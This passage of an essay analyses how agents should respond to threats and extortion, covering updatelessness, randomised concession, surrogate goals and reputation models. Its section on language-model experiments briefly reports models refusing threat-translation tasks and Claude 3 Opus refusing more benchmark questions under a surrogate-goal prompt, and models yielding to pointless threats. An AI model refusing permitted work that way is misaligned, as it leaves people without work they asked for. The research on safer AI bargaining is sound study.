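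The recent proposal to treat these theories as theories of commitment avoids much of this dispute. It requires only that the earlier self was right to make the commitment, not that refusing is rational once the letter has arrived, and Schwarz could accept that without changing his mind. The content of the commitment is still in dispute. No sensible person would promise in advance to refuse even when nobody is watching and the threat is proven to come from a fault, if they could make a promise with an exception for faults and keep it just as easily.

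A promise to refuse threats may be harder to keep if it makes an exception for faults. A frightened target with a deadline in 24 hours judges evidence poorly, and a clever blackmailer will supply convincing evidence of a fault. A target who knows this might reasonably prefer a promise without exceptions. If a real fault then occurs, he loses $1,000,000 because he could not trust himself to apply the exception correctly.

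Advocates of policy-choosing agents often argue that their agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one compares the agents. Among agents who already have a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, agents known for refusing may do better, because they receive fewer letters. He thinks that the second comparison is reasonable for an engineer designing an agent, but that its result depends on the environment. If somebody punished everyone who followed functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise to build an agent that follows a different theory.

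When a blackmailer is known to send letters regardless of how the target will respond, a refuser gets as many letters as a payer and loses more on each, so the payer does better both per letter and overall. This objection to refusing applies only to unconditional committers. If a predictor wrongly expects someone to pay and he loses $1,000,000 by refusing, his policy has still spared him letters from better-informed blackmailers. Someone who knowingly refuses a faulty program that sends letters regardless gets that benefit only if paying the program would also have attracted those blackmailers.

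### Relying on what one believed beforehand

An updateless agent uses its prior, the beliefs it held before any letter arrived, to judge whether he could have done so. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay from 2024, illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100 after seeing heads, although it knows it will get nothing back.

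An updateless agent that refuses a committer it has identified accepts a large loss in its actual situation for the sake of situations in which refusing would have deterred an adversary. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent thought those situations were.

Two updateless agents with the same goals and the same evidence about the letter in front of them could still disagree about whether to pay. In the example of the 100 adversaries, both agents might be able to recognise a blind adversary but not find out what blinded it. Both believe that ten were blind from the start. One expects twenty more to blind themselves if it pays blind adversaries, so it pays, expecting to lose $30 million rather than the $50 million it would lose by refusing. The other expects sixty more, so it refuses, because it expects paying to cost $70 million. If the true number is twenty, refusing costs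 the second agent $20 million more than paying would have.

An updateless agent can plan to learn from experience. For example, its policy might be to start paying if deliberate blindness turns out to be rare. But this works only if its prior includes that possibility, and an agent that fixed its policy early, perhaps to win a commitment race, may have left out a lot. Kokotajlo writes in *The Commitment Races problem* that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

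Learning whether adversaries are committed can also make a target easier to exploit. If adversaries know that a target will give in once it discovers that they are committed, they will make sure it discovers this. The target can protect itself by not looking, but then it will also miss the genuine faults. According to the 2024 essay, the target can't solve this by gathering all the evidence first and then deciding which parts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on the evidence, and adversaries could exploit that too.

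Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such traps, since they will respond to demands in a way that leaves nobody better off for having committed first. His own proposal has the target give in some of the time. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that has a prior and only wants to do as well as possible according to that prior. But it finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at beliefs, or ideas of fairness, compatible enough to keep them out of conflict. Some might have "trapped" priors, which stop them from ever acquiring the evidence that would correct those priors.

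Wrong beliefs about responsive adversaries do a refuser little harm if those adversaries predict well, because they foresee the refusal and send no threat. The wrong beliefs become harmful when adversaries send threats anyway. Even then, the target doesn't need an exact estimate. If ten in a hundred adversaries are committers, it only has to judge correctly whether more or fewer than forty of the other ninety would deliberately avoid predicting its response in order to get paid.

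## Conceding some of the time, and giving the threatener a harmless target

A target can also give in some of the time. Yudkowsky's proposal for ensuring that nobody gains by committing first works this way, and Mikhail Samin's September 2024 post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which also exists as a paper, applies it to threats.

The method grew out of a problem about fairness. In Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they cooperate throughout, each gets 12 points, and if they never cooperate, each gets 8. The first agent insists on a deal that would give it 14 points and the second 9. The second would get more by accepting than by never cooperating, but if it is known to accept such deals, it won't be offered better ones. Yudkowsky suggested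 that it could instead accept an outcome such as 10 points for itself and 11 for the first agent. The first agent would have got 12 by being fair, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what it thinks it deserves.

This only works if there is an intermediate deal to accept. Mechanical Blackmail has none, but a target can create one by choosing at random.

### Setting the concession probability

Samin starts with a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Suppose an even split is fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer half. For an offer of $1, the responder would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. The responder still gets something most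 of the time, while a responder who rejected every unfair offer would get nothing from them.

The word "slightly" matters because at exactly 5/6, the proposer would do equally well by being fair or unfair, and a proposer with even a little malice would be unfair.

One reader of the post had come up with a simpler rule, under which the responder accepts an offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice. But the responder accepts $4 only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under Samin's rule, and the reader saw no obvious way to extend the simpler rule to threats in general.

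Samin's rule does extend. Let *F* be what the adversary gets by dealing fairly, *W* what it gets if it makes its demand and the target gives in, and *L* what it gets if the target refuses. If the target gives in with probability *p*, the demand earns the adversary *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is less than *F* when

*p* < (*F* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

The right-hand side is the highest concession probability that still gives a responsive adversary no reason to make the demand.

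### Chicken against a driver who won't swerve

Samin's main example of a threat is a game of Chicken. If neither driver swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. The drivers could also toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each would then get 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair result.

Now suppose one driver commits to going straight. With *F* = 2, *W* = 5 and *L* = −100, the limit is 102/105, or about 97.1%. If the target swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given him. The target averages −0.97 − 3 = −3.97.

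An unconditional committer goes straight whatever the target does, so the target would have done better to swerve every time and lose 1. To deter other drivers, the target loses an extra 2.97 on average in each encounter with a committer. Never swerving would also deter those drivers, but the target would then lose 100 each time it met a committer.

If responsive drivers know the target's policy and toss the coin whenever going straight wouldn't pay, the three policies compare as follows.

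| Target's policy | Against a committer | Against a responsive driver | Beats always swerving if the share of committers is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | – |
| Swerve 97% of the time | −3.97 | 2 | 50% |
| Never swerve | −100 | 2 | 2.9% |

Swerving 97% of the time is a large improvement over never swerving, because the target only has to believe that committers are in the minority, rather than be confident that they are very rare.

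It also helps in judging Samin's advice to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. Suppose a target can recognise stones and makes an exception by always swerving for them. It gains 2.97 on each genuine stone. But anyone who turns himself into a stone to exploit the exception lowers the target's payoff by 3, from the 2 it would have had from the coin toss to −1. One imitator per genuine stone is enough to cancel the gain. A target that otherwise never swerves would gain 99 per genuine stone from the exception, enough to offset the losses from 33 imitators.

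So the advice is reasonable in Chicken, where a driver loses little by following it and the exception could easily lead others to imitate the stone. It is still a mistake if nobody can imitate the stone. A driver who goes straight at a natural boulder 3% of the time loses 2.97 on average and deters nobody, and Samin agrees that one should simply swerve for such a boulder.

The rule also gives a partial answer to the example of the rock with "$9" painted on it. If the target accepts the remaining $1 with a probability just under 5/9, the rock averages less than $5, so nobody would choose to become such a rock to exploit that target. But the target's own average falls from $1 to about 56 cents, and if nobody chose to make the rock, lowering its earnings doesn't change its offer.

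### When the threat is cheap to carry out

Chicken is a favourable case because a crash is terrible for the committed driver as well. In plain extortion, the adversary gets nothing if it leaves the target alone, gains the price *c* if the target pays, and loses *k*, its cost of carrying out the threat, if the target refuses. With *F* = 0, *W* = *c* and *L* = −*k*, the target has to keep its concession probability below

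*k*/(*c* + *k*).

This is the same ratio that determined how accurately a target had to read a blind committer before blind commitment became profitable. If the adversary loses *t* by making the threat, whatever happens next, the limit rises to (*k* + *t*)/(*c* + *k*).

In Mechanical Blackmail, making the threat costs nothing, but publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 and she demands only $1,000. The target can therefore randomise, paying about 99.9% of the time, without making blackmail profitable. If a fault starts the program, this policy loses just over $1,998 on average, compared with $1,000 for always paying and $1,000,000 for always refusing. Randomising thus removes nearly all of the danger that made refusal seem so risky in this case.

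Most extortionists have less to lose. At the limit, and still assuming that *t* is zero, each committer costs the target *c*(*h* + *k*)/(*c* + *k*) on average, where *h* is the harm from a refusal. A payer loses *c* to every potential adversary, so the break-even share of committers is

(*c* + *k*)/(*h* + *k*).

If *k* is zero, this is the familiar *c*/*h*. The table applies it to the running example, with a price of $1 million and a harm of $5 million.

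| Adversary's cost of carrying out the threat | Highest safe concession probability | Target's average loss to a committer | Break-even share of committers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $5 million | 20% |
| $10,000 | 1% | $4.96 million | 20.2% |
| $100,000 | 9% | $4.64 million | 21.6% |
| $1 million | 50% | $3 million | 33% |
| $5 million | 83% | $1.67 million | 60% |

When carrying out the threat costs the adversary very little, the rule is almost the same as refusing every time. If someone can ruin a company by pressing a key, *k* is close to zero and the company gains almost nothing by randomising. The target can pay more often if making the threat is expensive. If the adversary had to spend $500,000 before making its demand, the target could pay about half the time even with *k* at $10,000.

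If the target knows these costs, it should either concede as often as it can without attracting responsive adversaries, or always concede. Below the limit, those adversaries stay away, so conceding more often just reduces the harm from committers. Above the limit, everybody makes the demand, so the target might as well always concede and avoid the harm altogether.

If the adversary benefits from the harm, *k* is negative and no concession probability will deter it. Conceding may then be the target's best option, as when a borrower pays a lender who would otherwise repossess the house.

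A high *k* is also a reason to doubt the threat. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) modelled an adversary who can't bind himself to carry out the threat or to refrain from it after payment. He can't extract any money if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. A target should therefore pay 99.9% of the time only if the blackmailer is committed, for example because a program she can't stop will publish the material. If she still has to publish it herself, the target can refuse every time, unless she is irrational enough to go through with it.

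### Unknown costs, repeated demands and foreseeable dice

A target rarely knows exactly how much carrying out a threat would hurt the adversary. Samin recommends that the target refuse outright if it knows nothing about the adversary's payoffs. If it knows something about them, it should concede only at a rate it is certain won't encourage the threat.

This caution is justified because overestimating *k* is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the target in the running example believes that *k* is $1 million and pays just under half the time, but *k* is really $500,000. The true limit is 33%, so every responsive adversary makes the demand and earns about $250,000 on average. The target loses an average of about $3 million to each of them, three times what it would have lost by always paying, because it suffers the threatened harm about half the time.

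Adversaries can take advantage of a target that randomises whether it concedes. In most accounts of coercion, a threatener wants the victim to believe that carrying out the threat would be easy. Against a target that randomises, a visibly committed threatener has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying it out would hurt him.

A commenter pointed out that Samin's caution seems to conflict with his advice about stones. Somebody who sees only a stone doesn't know its payoffs, so the advice for unknown payoffs would be to refuse. Samin replied that the stone belongs to a game with known payoffs. That resolves the contradiction but excludes many of the cases in which a target would most want guidance, including a letter from somebody it knows nothing about.

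Repeated offers cause a different problem. One reader imagined dividing 12 tokens with someone who offers 1, then 2 if the target rejects that, and so on. A target that judges each offer separately will get a fair share at best. If it resolves to consider only a fair offer after its first rejection, the other side can open with an unfair offer that the target accepts about half the time, then make a fair one if rejected. With $10 to divide, that gives the other side about $7 on average.

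One suggested remedy was to reject every opening offer, explain the policy, and randomise only over the other side's final offer. The first reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. Refusing to reopen negotiations would lose those deals, and the target often can't tell an honest improvement from a tactic.

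If a kidnapper makes his demand three times before acting, and the family decides afresh each time with a 50% chance of paying, he has an 87.5% chance of getting the money. To keep his chance at 50%, the family would have to make one random choice for the whole kidnapping and stick to it.

Randomising deters an adversary who knows the target's probabilities only if she can't also foresee the outcome. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail can predict how a target's dice will land as well as its policy, she will write only to targets whose dice will come up "pay". She then collects $1,000 from 99.9% of the targets who use this rule and never has to publish anything.

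Even if a target has a reliable way to randomise, it is hard to explain why it should act on the result. Once a committed demand has arrived, the average result of randomising lies between the results of paying and refusing, so it can't be better than both. A causal agent would just pay. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers several justifications for choosing actions at random and concludes that doing so is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences. A policy-choosing agent has the same justification for randomising as for refusing, and in both cases it fails against a committer when nobody else is watching.

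A reader of the post asked how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives. Another suggested being unpredictable to the other side without being truly random, as nuclear powers often are. A government might find that easier to defend than rolling a die to decide a hostage's fate, but kidnappers would find it harder to verify that the government wasn't paying more often than it should.

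Small disagreements about fairness in the division game lead to few rejections, but one commenter thought that in complicated real negotiations the losses could be almost as large as if the target never gave in. Letting the target revise its idea of fairness after many rejections might help, but it might also make the target exploitable again. Samin would allow such revision among children learning to play together, but not among strangers with very different values.

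### A platinum sphere

Randomising reduces how often a target suffers the threatened harm. A target can also make the harm itself unimportant by adopting a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about some otherwise meaningless outcome as much as it cares about what an adversary would normally threaten. If adversaries then threaten the meaningless outcome, nothing of value is lost when they follow through.

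Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He was then working at the Center, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann published the first account a year later and coined the name "surrogate goals". Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To prevent this, she makes herself care intensely that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive.

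Alice may still lose her money, because the trick works only if she gives in to sphere threats as often as she would have given in to death threats. She gains only when Bob carries out a threat, so a surrogate goal is most useful to a target that often refuses. In the simple model, if half the committers who threaten a refuser aim at the surrogate, the refuser's average loss halves and the break-even share in the running example rises from 20% to 40%.

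The new goal must not interfere with the rest of Alice's life, which is why Baumann chose a kind of sphere that almost never occurs naturally. Bob should also be unable to attack both goals with one act. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, he could attack both by threatening to kill her. He should, however, be able to make the surrogate threat bigger, since otherwise he will add a death threat when he wants a stronger one. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice care more about larger spheres.

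The change also shouldn't make threatening Alice more or less attractive. If making spheres were easier than committing murder, she would receive more threats. If it were harder, Bob might go on threatening her life, or punish her for changing her goals. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that this balance is hard to get right because in most settings either the threatener or the target won't know exactly how attractive one kind of threat is compared with the other.

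Yudkowsky objected that Alice wouldn't keep the goal. Once she really cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them to threaten her. Baumann thinks she could deal with this by also coming to value keeping her new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of responding to sphere threats as if they mattered.

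The difficulty returns when an owner uses an agent to act for them. The owner loses nothing if the adversary makes a sphere, so they would like the agent to refuse sphere threats more often. An adversary who expects more refusals will go back to threatening the owner.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could respond equally to ordinary threats and to threats against a surrogate goal, which was to prevent people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each containing one threat of each kind, and both threats would cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about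 the restaurant or to burn the same sum.

Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. These versions were necessary because, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Some models never gave in to any threat. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions before the models' ordinary behaviour was varied enough to test.

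They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the corresponding real threats.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and then respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
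- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The separate conversations were meant to keep the model from knowing, when it made its decision, that the original threat was harmless. A model that knew this might be less willing to give in.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse. The same two methods also left responses to real threats almost unchanged. (GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.)

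The methods differed more in their side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, a model could prevent money from burning when nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change what the model did in these cases. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the models reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on standard tests of ability, mainly because Opus refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall.

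These models were already old when the paper appeared, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. More capable models may well be better at the detection and translation. But the experiments tested only the target's behavior, since the scenarios fixed which threat the adversary made. They show that a target can treat burning money like a real threat, but not whether an adversary would believe this and choose to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

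The Center on Long-Term Risk has since started testing whether models make commitments that would rule out such arrangements later. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center has published a brief report on this initial work, but limited capacity is holding back progress.

### Deflecting an adversary who never looks

An adversary can ignore whether a target will give in and still care what the target values. Suppose a fanatic has decided to threaten Alice whatever her policy is, but studies her to find out what she fears most. Refusal won't stop him, but a surrogate goal might work, since he could learn about the sphere and threaten to make one instead. This is an advantage over refusal and randomised concession, which can deter only adversaries who care how the target will respond.

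A surrogate goal doesn't help against an adversary who ignores what the target cares about. A faulty program that publishes secrets will publish them whatever surrogate goal its victim has adopted. Nor does it help against someone who committed himself before the target adopted the goal, or who heard about the goal and took it for a ruse. Baumann points out that the target is no worse off in such cases, because it still cares about its original goals and can respond to threats against them as it did before. A surrogate goal also won't deflect a killer who wants his victim dead, even if he knows she has one.

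If many targets adopted the same surrogate goal, an adversary might aim at it without examining each target. The man who writes to every dentist, for example, could learn that dentists in general hate to see money burned. But Baumann expects a shared goal to be hard to coordinate. A target with an unusual surrogate goal might receive fewer threats, so individuals could have a reason to depart from the common one.

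If the target treats real and surrogate threats equally, an adversary also has no reason to prefer the harmless kind. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the obvious solution of making the target somewhat less willing to give in to real threats. They didn't test it, and they warn that it could backfire if the adversary ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. In the running example with *k* at $1 million, suppose the target pays just under 50% of the time when the threat is against the surrogate, but only 40% of the time when it is real. An adversary who never checked for a surrogate goal will make the real threat, and the target's average loss to him rises from $3 million to $3.4 million.

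## Inferring whether an adversary's commitment depended on a prediction

Responsive adversaries mostly leave known refusers alone, so a refuser learns something about the sender as soon as a demand arrives. Take 1,000 adversaries who would all threaten a known payer. Fifty are unconditional committers, and the other 950 misjudge one refuser in fifty. A known refuser hears from the 50 committers and from 19 people who have misjudged it, so the chance that any one demand came from a committer is 50/69, or about 72%. In symbols, the chance is

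*s* / [*s* + *e*(1 − *s*)],

with *s* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.02. A known payer hears from all 1,000, so for a payer the chance stays at 5%. Two neighbours could open identical letters on the same morning, and the one who never pays would have far more reason to think that the sender had ignored her policy.

As responsive adversaries get better at predicting, a larger share of the demands a refuser receives comes from unconditional committers. If responsive adversaries misjudge only one refuser in a thousand, that share is about 98%. Refusal is then deterring almost every adversary it can, but the refuser sees no evidence of the ones it deterred and deals almost entirely with those it could not deter.

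Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that crises between states show a similar selection effect. Rational challengers choose which disputes to enter based on how likely they think the defender is to fight. When a defender looks very likely to fight, those who challenge it anyway tend to be the ones who care most about the issue, so its threats are less likely to make them back down, even though those threats are more credible than most. Anyone who judged credibility only by crises that had already begun would underestimate how credible such threats are.

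Refusing still loses less than becoming known to pay. If each adversary demands $1 million and does $5 million of harm when refused, the refuser loses $345 million to its 69 adversaries, $276 million more than if it had paid them all. But once it is known to pay, the other 931 will send threats too, and it will lose $1 billion.

The 72% also helps little in deciding how to respond to a particular letter. An adversary who misjudged the target may be just as committed as one who never made a prediction, and refusing either would then cost $5 million. A causal agent would pay even if the figure were 5%. A policy-choosing agent needs to know how many more letters a policy of paying would bring, which can't be inferred from the figure. The target also can't adopt a rule of paying anyone who threatens a known refuser, because it would then no longer be a refuser. It needs some other way to tell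 the 50 committers from the 950 responsive adversaries.

### Evidence about the sender

Further evidence shifts the odds according to how much more often committers produce it than responsive adversaries do. If 80% of committers send their demands in bulk and 10% of responsive adversaries do, a bulk demand multiplies the odds that the sender is a committer by eight. For the refuser, the chance rises from 72% to about 95%, and for the payer from 5% to about 30%.

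These frequencies may change once adversaries learn that targets act on them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that both sides want to look committed whatever their real policy is, so a rational agent should adjust its beliefs only as much as the strength of the signal warrants. The table lists some signs that an adversary ignored the target's policy, and how a responsive adversary could produce each one.

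| Sign | Why it suggests a committer | How a responsive adversary could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of research on the target | Without research, he had little basis for a prediction | Do the research and keep it out of the letter |
| The demand is not tailored to the target | He may not have considered individual targets | Use a form letter |
| Many other people received the same demand | He doesn't seem to have selected anyone | Send extra copies as decoys |
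| He gains from doing the harm | He has no reason to avoid refusers | Pretend to have a grudge (a mortgage contract is harder to fake) |
| He has threatened known refusers before | Expecting a refusal didn't stop him | Threaten a few refusers on purpose and bear the cost |
| His code or written orders include no check on the target | Nothing in them depends on a prediction | Choose the targets before running the code or giving the orders |

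Researching a target or tailoring a threat to it is weak evidence either way about whether an adversary's commitment depended on a prediction. An adversary may look up a target's income only to decide how much to demand, without considering whether the target gives in to threats. Research into how the target handled earlier demands is much stronger evidence that the commitment depended on a prediction. If targets pay only adversaries who didn't predict their response, adversaries have a reason to hide this kind of research, so evidence that they did it is more trustworthy than evidence that they didn't.

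Code can mislead even when it is genuine and the target can read every line. A program might send the same demand to every address on a list and publish the secrets of everyone who doesn't pay. The program makes no predictions, but its author may have already removed the people they expected to refuse. To tell whether the threat depended on a prediction, the target would have to know how the author made the list, which the code doesn't show.

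Evidence that an adversary is committed is also easy to mistake for evidence that the commitment didn't depend on a prediction. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a threatener might carry out part of a threat to show that he is serious. A photographer blackmailing a couple will probably publish the rest of his pictures if he has already published one. But he could have chosen the couple because he expected them to pay. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail could also prove her commitment, and hers did depend on a prediction.

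Other targets can provide better evidence. Suppose the refuser discovers that a second known refuser received a demand from the same adversary. If his mistakes about the two are independent, a responsive adversary would make both only once in 2,500 cases, and the chance that he is a committer rises from 72% to over 99%. (The mistakes may well not be independent, since he could have bought one bad list with both names on it.)

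An adversary can fabricate this record too, but it costs him money. If carrying out a threat costs $100,000, carrying out threats against ten refusers costs $1 million. He recovers that from the first person the record convinces to pay, and he can then use the record to collect from others at no further cost.

### How good an imitation has to be

Suppose a target pays only adversaries who appear to be unresponsive and refuses everybody else. Let *m* now be the chance that a responsive adversary passes as unresponsive. If he passes he gains the price *c*, and if he fails he has to carry out the threat, at a cost of *k*. If making the threat costs nothing, responsive adversaries therefore stay away as long as

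*m* < *k*/(*c* + *k*).

The same limit applies to a target that concedes at random, because a responsive adversary has the same incentive to threaten whether his chance of payment comes from randomisation or from errors in the test. But the test is much better for the target when the threat comes from a real committer. With *k* at $100,000 in the running example, a target that randomises up to the limit loses $4.64 million to each committer, while one that recognises and pays committers loses $1 million.

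Going even slightly over the limit can greatly increase the target's losses. Suppose there are 100 potential adversaries, and five are committers whom the target always recognises. The limit is then about 9.1%. If imitators would pass 9% of the time, none of them tries, and the target loses $5 million. If they would pass 10% of the time, each expects to gain $10,000 by trying, so all 95 do. On average, the target pays nine or ten of them and refuses the other 85 or so, suffering the threatened harm each time. It loses $442 million in total, compared with $25 million for refusing everyone and $100 million for paying everyone.

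Most of that loss comes from imitators who fail the test and then carry out their threats. If they could drop their threats at no cost, all 95 would try, however small their chance of passing, but the target would lose only what it paid to those who passed. With *m* at 10%, its total loss would be $14.5 million, still less than it would lose by refusing everyone. The rule would save money as long as *m* stayed below about 21%.

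Adversaries may also be able to learn in advance whether they will pass, for instance by showing a draft letter to someone who knows how the target judges adversaries. Only those with a convincing disguise would then write. Each would collect $1 million with no risk of failure, so *k* would not deter them. The target would again do better than a refuser only if fewer than about 21% of responsive adversaries had such a disguise.

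A target with a mediocre test can pay a randomly chosen share of those who pass it. If imitators pass 30% of the time and *k* is $100,000, the target can pay 30% of those who pass, which keeps an imitator's overall chance of payment at 9%. Real committers then cost the target an average of $3.8 million each.

### Rational players who imitate obstinate ones

The economists Kreps and Wilson modelled this kind of imitation in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). In their model, a monopolist faces a series of firms that might enter its markets, one after another. Fighting an entrant costs an ordinary monopolist more than tolerating it, but there is a small chance that this monopolist enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist therefore has a reason to fight early entrants to pass as one that enjoys it.

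In terms of threats, entering is like refusing to pay, and fighting is like carrying out the threat. In the example Kreps and Wilson work through, the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting is 10%, and an entrant gains as much from being tolerated as it loses from a fight. With 100 potential entrants, the first 97 stay out. For an extortionist whose price is a fifth of the harm, the same formula has the first 99 targets pay and only the last refuse. He doesn't have to hurt any of the 99, although he would certainly punish a refusal by any of the first 98. (If the 99th refused, he would do so a little under half the time.)

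In this model, a target can also learn little from seeing an adversary carry out a threat. While many targets remain, an ordinary adversary would punish every refusal, and so would one that enjoys punishing, so the punishment isn't evidence of either kind. It becomes informative only towards the end, when the ordinary adversary has less future income to protect. With three entrants left in Kreps and Wilson's example, an ordinary monopolist fights one time in three, so a fight raises the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting from 10% to 25%. If the monopolist ever tolerates an entrant, later entrants take this as proof that it is ordinary.

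Kreps and Wilson's entrants do whatever is best given what they believe about the monopolist, as causal agents would. If a target were known to refuse whatever it believed, an adversary who only pretended to enjoy inflicting harm would have to inflict it at a loss to keep up the pretence. But the target would also suffer the harm each time it met an adversary who really did enjoy inflicting it.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, let both sides pretend. Two people are dividing a surplus, and each might be an obstinate type who always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. A rational bargainer begins by choosing an obstinate type to imitate. If *z* is the prior chance that someone is obstinate, π the share of obstinate types who make a particular demand, and μ the chance that a rational bargainer makes it, the chance that somebody who makes the demand is really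 obstinate is

*z*π / [*z*π + (1 − *z*)μ].

A demand is weaker evidence of obstinacy when more rational bargainers imitate it. If 1% of people are obstinate and they all demand 60%, someone who makes that demand has about a 50% chance of being obstinate when one rational bargainer in a hundred copies them. The chance falls to about 2% when half do.

In Abreu and Gul's model, two bargainers make incompatible demands and then wait for each other to give in. A bargainer who holds out longer looks more likely to be obstinate, because only rational bargainers concede. Suppose both demand 60%, each starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, and each day of delay reduces the surplus's value to each of them by 1%. Someone still holding out after 115 days then has a 10% chance of being obstinate, and someone still holding out after 230 days is certain to be. A target with a deadline in 24 hours can't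 use this test.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

Even a few real committers can lead many others to imitate them. In the introductory example of *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015), country A can attack country B, which can then surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, a strategic leader of A agrees to an armistice, but a crazy one always chooses total war. B's payoff is 1 for surrendering, 1.1 for an armistice and 0 for total war. There is a 1% chance that A's leader is crazy.

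If strategic leaders never attacked, B would assume that every attacker was crazy, so B would surrender, which would give strategic leaders a reason to attack. If strategic leaders always attacked, B would always retaliate. In equilibrium, a strategic leader attacks about 10% of the time and B retaliates against about 91% of attacks. The chance of war is therefore about 10%, and about 90% of wars are between two strategic leaders.

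Here, a strategic leader does as well on average by keeping the peace as by pretending to be crazy. In the full model, where either side may be crazy, Acharya and Grillo find that a leader gains from pretending once the other side thinks he is likely enough to be crazy. If each side thinks the other is very unlikely to be crazy, both still pretend some of the time but gain nothing from it.

Bluffing extortionists can multiply in a similar way. A target that can't tell bluffers from committers, and decides only after receiving a demand, pays whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds *c*/*h*, the price demanded divided by the harm threatened. If the harm is five times the price, the target keeps paying until bluffers outnumber committers four to one.

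### Leaders who pretended to be mad

Political scientists who study "madman theory", the idea that a leader can make a ruinous threat believable by seeming mad, have examined how convincingly real people can keep up this pretence. Richard Nixon used the phrase when he told his adviser H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. Ellsberg had worked out much of the reasoning in 1959, but later said he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

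Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, argue that trying to coerce an adversary by seeming unpredictable usually fails, often because the other side misses or misunderstands the signal. In 1969, Nixon secretly put some nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. He picked forces whose movements the American public and allied governments wouldn't notice. The Soviets noticed the change but didn't know the reason for it. The alert also led to a near-accident with a nuclear-armed bomber.

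The other side may understand a signal and still not believe it. In 1958, Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to negotiate over Berlin and made drunken threats of nuclear war. The British foreign secretary thought he was a madman like Hitler. Nixon, who had watched him pound the table in Moscow, decided that the madness was an act, and Khrushchev eventually backed down.

Leaders can also reveal that their commitments are conditional by responding to costs. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) notes that President Trump withdrew his more extreme tariffs after markets fell that April. Some Wall Street observers reportedly began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

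A leader who seems completely mad has the opposite problem. Nobody expects him to keep his side of a bargain, so the target gains little by conceding. If *q*, the chance that the harm comes even after the target concedes, is high, refusing is the better choice. A successful imitator has to seem indifferent to whether the target will refuse, but certain to stop if it concedes.

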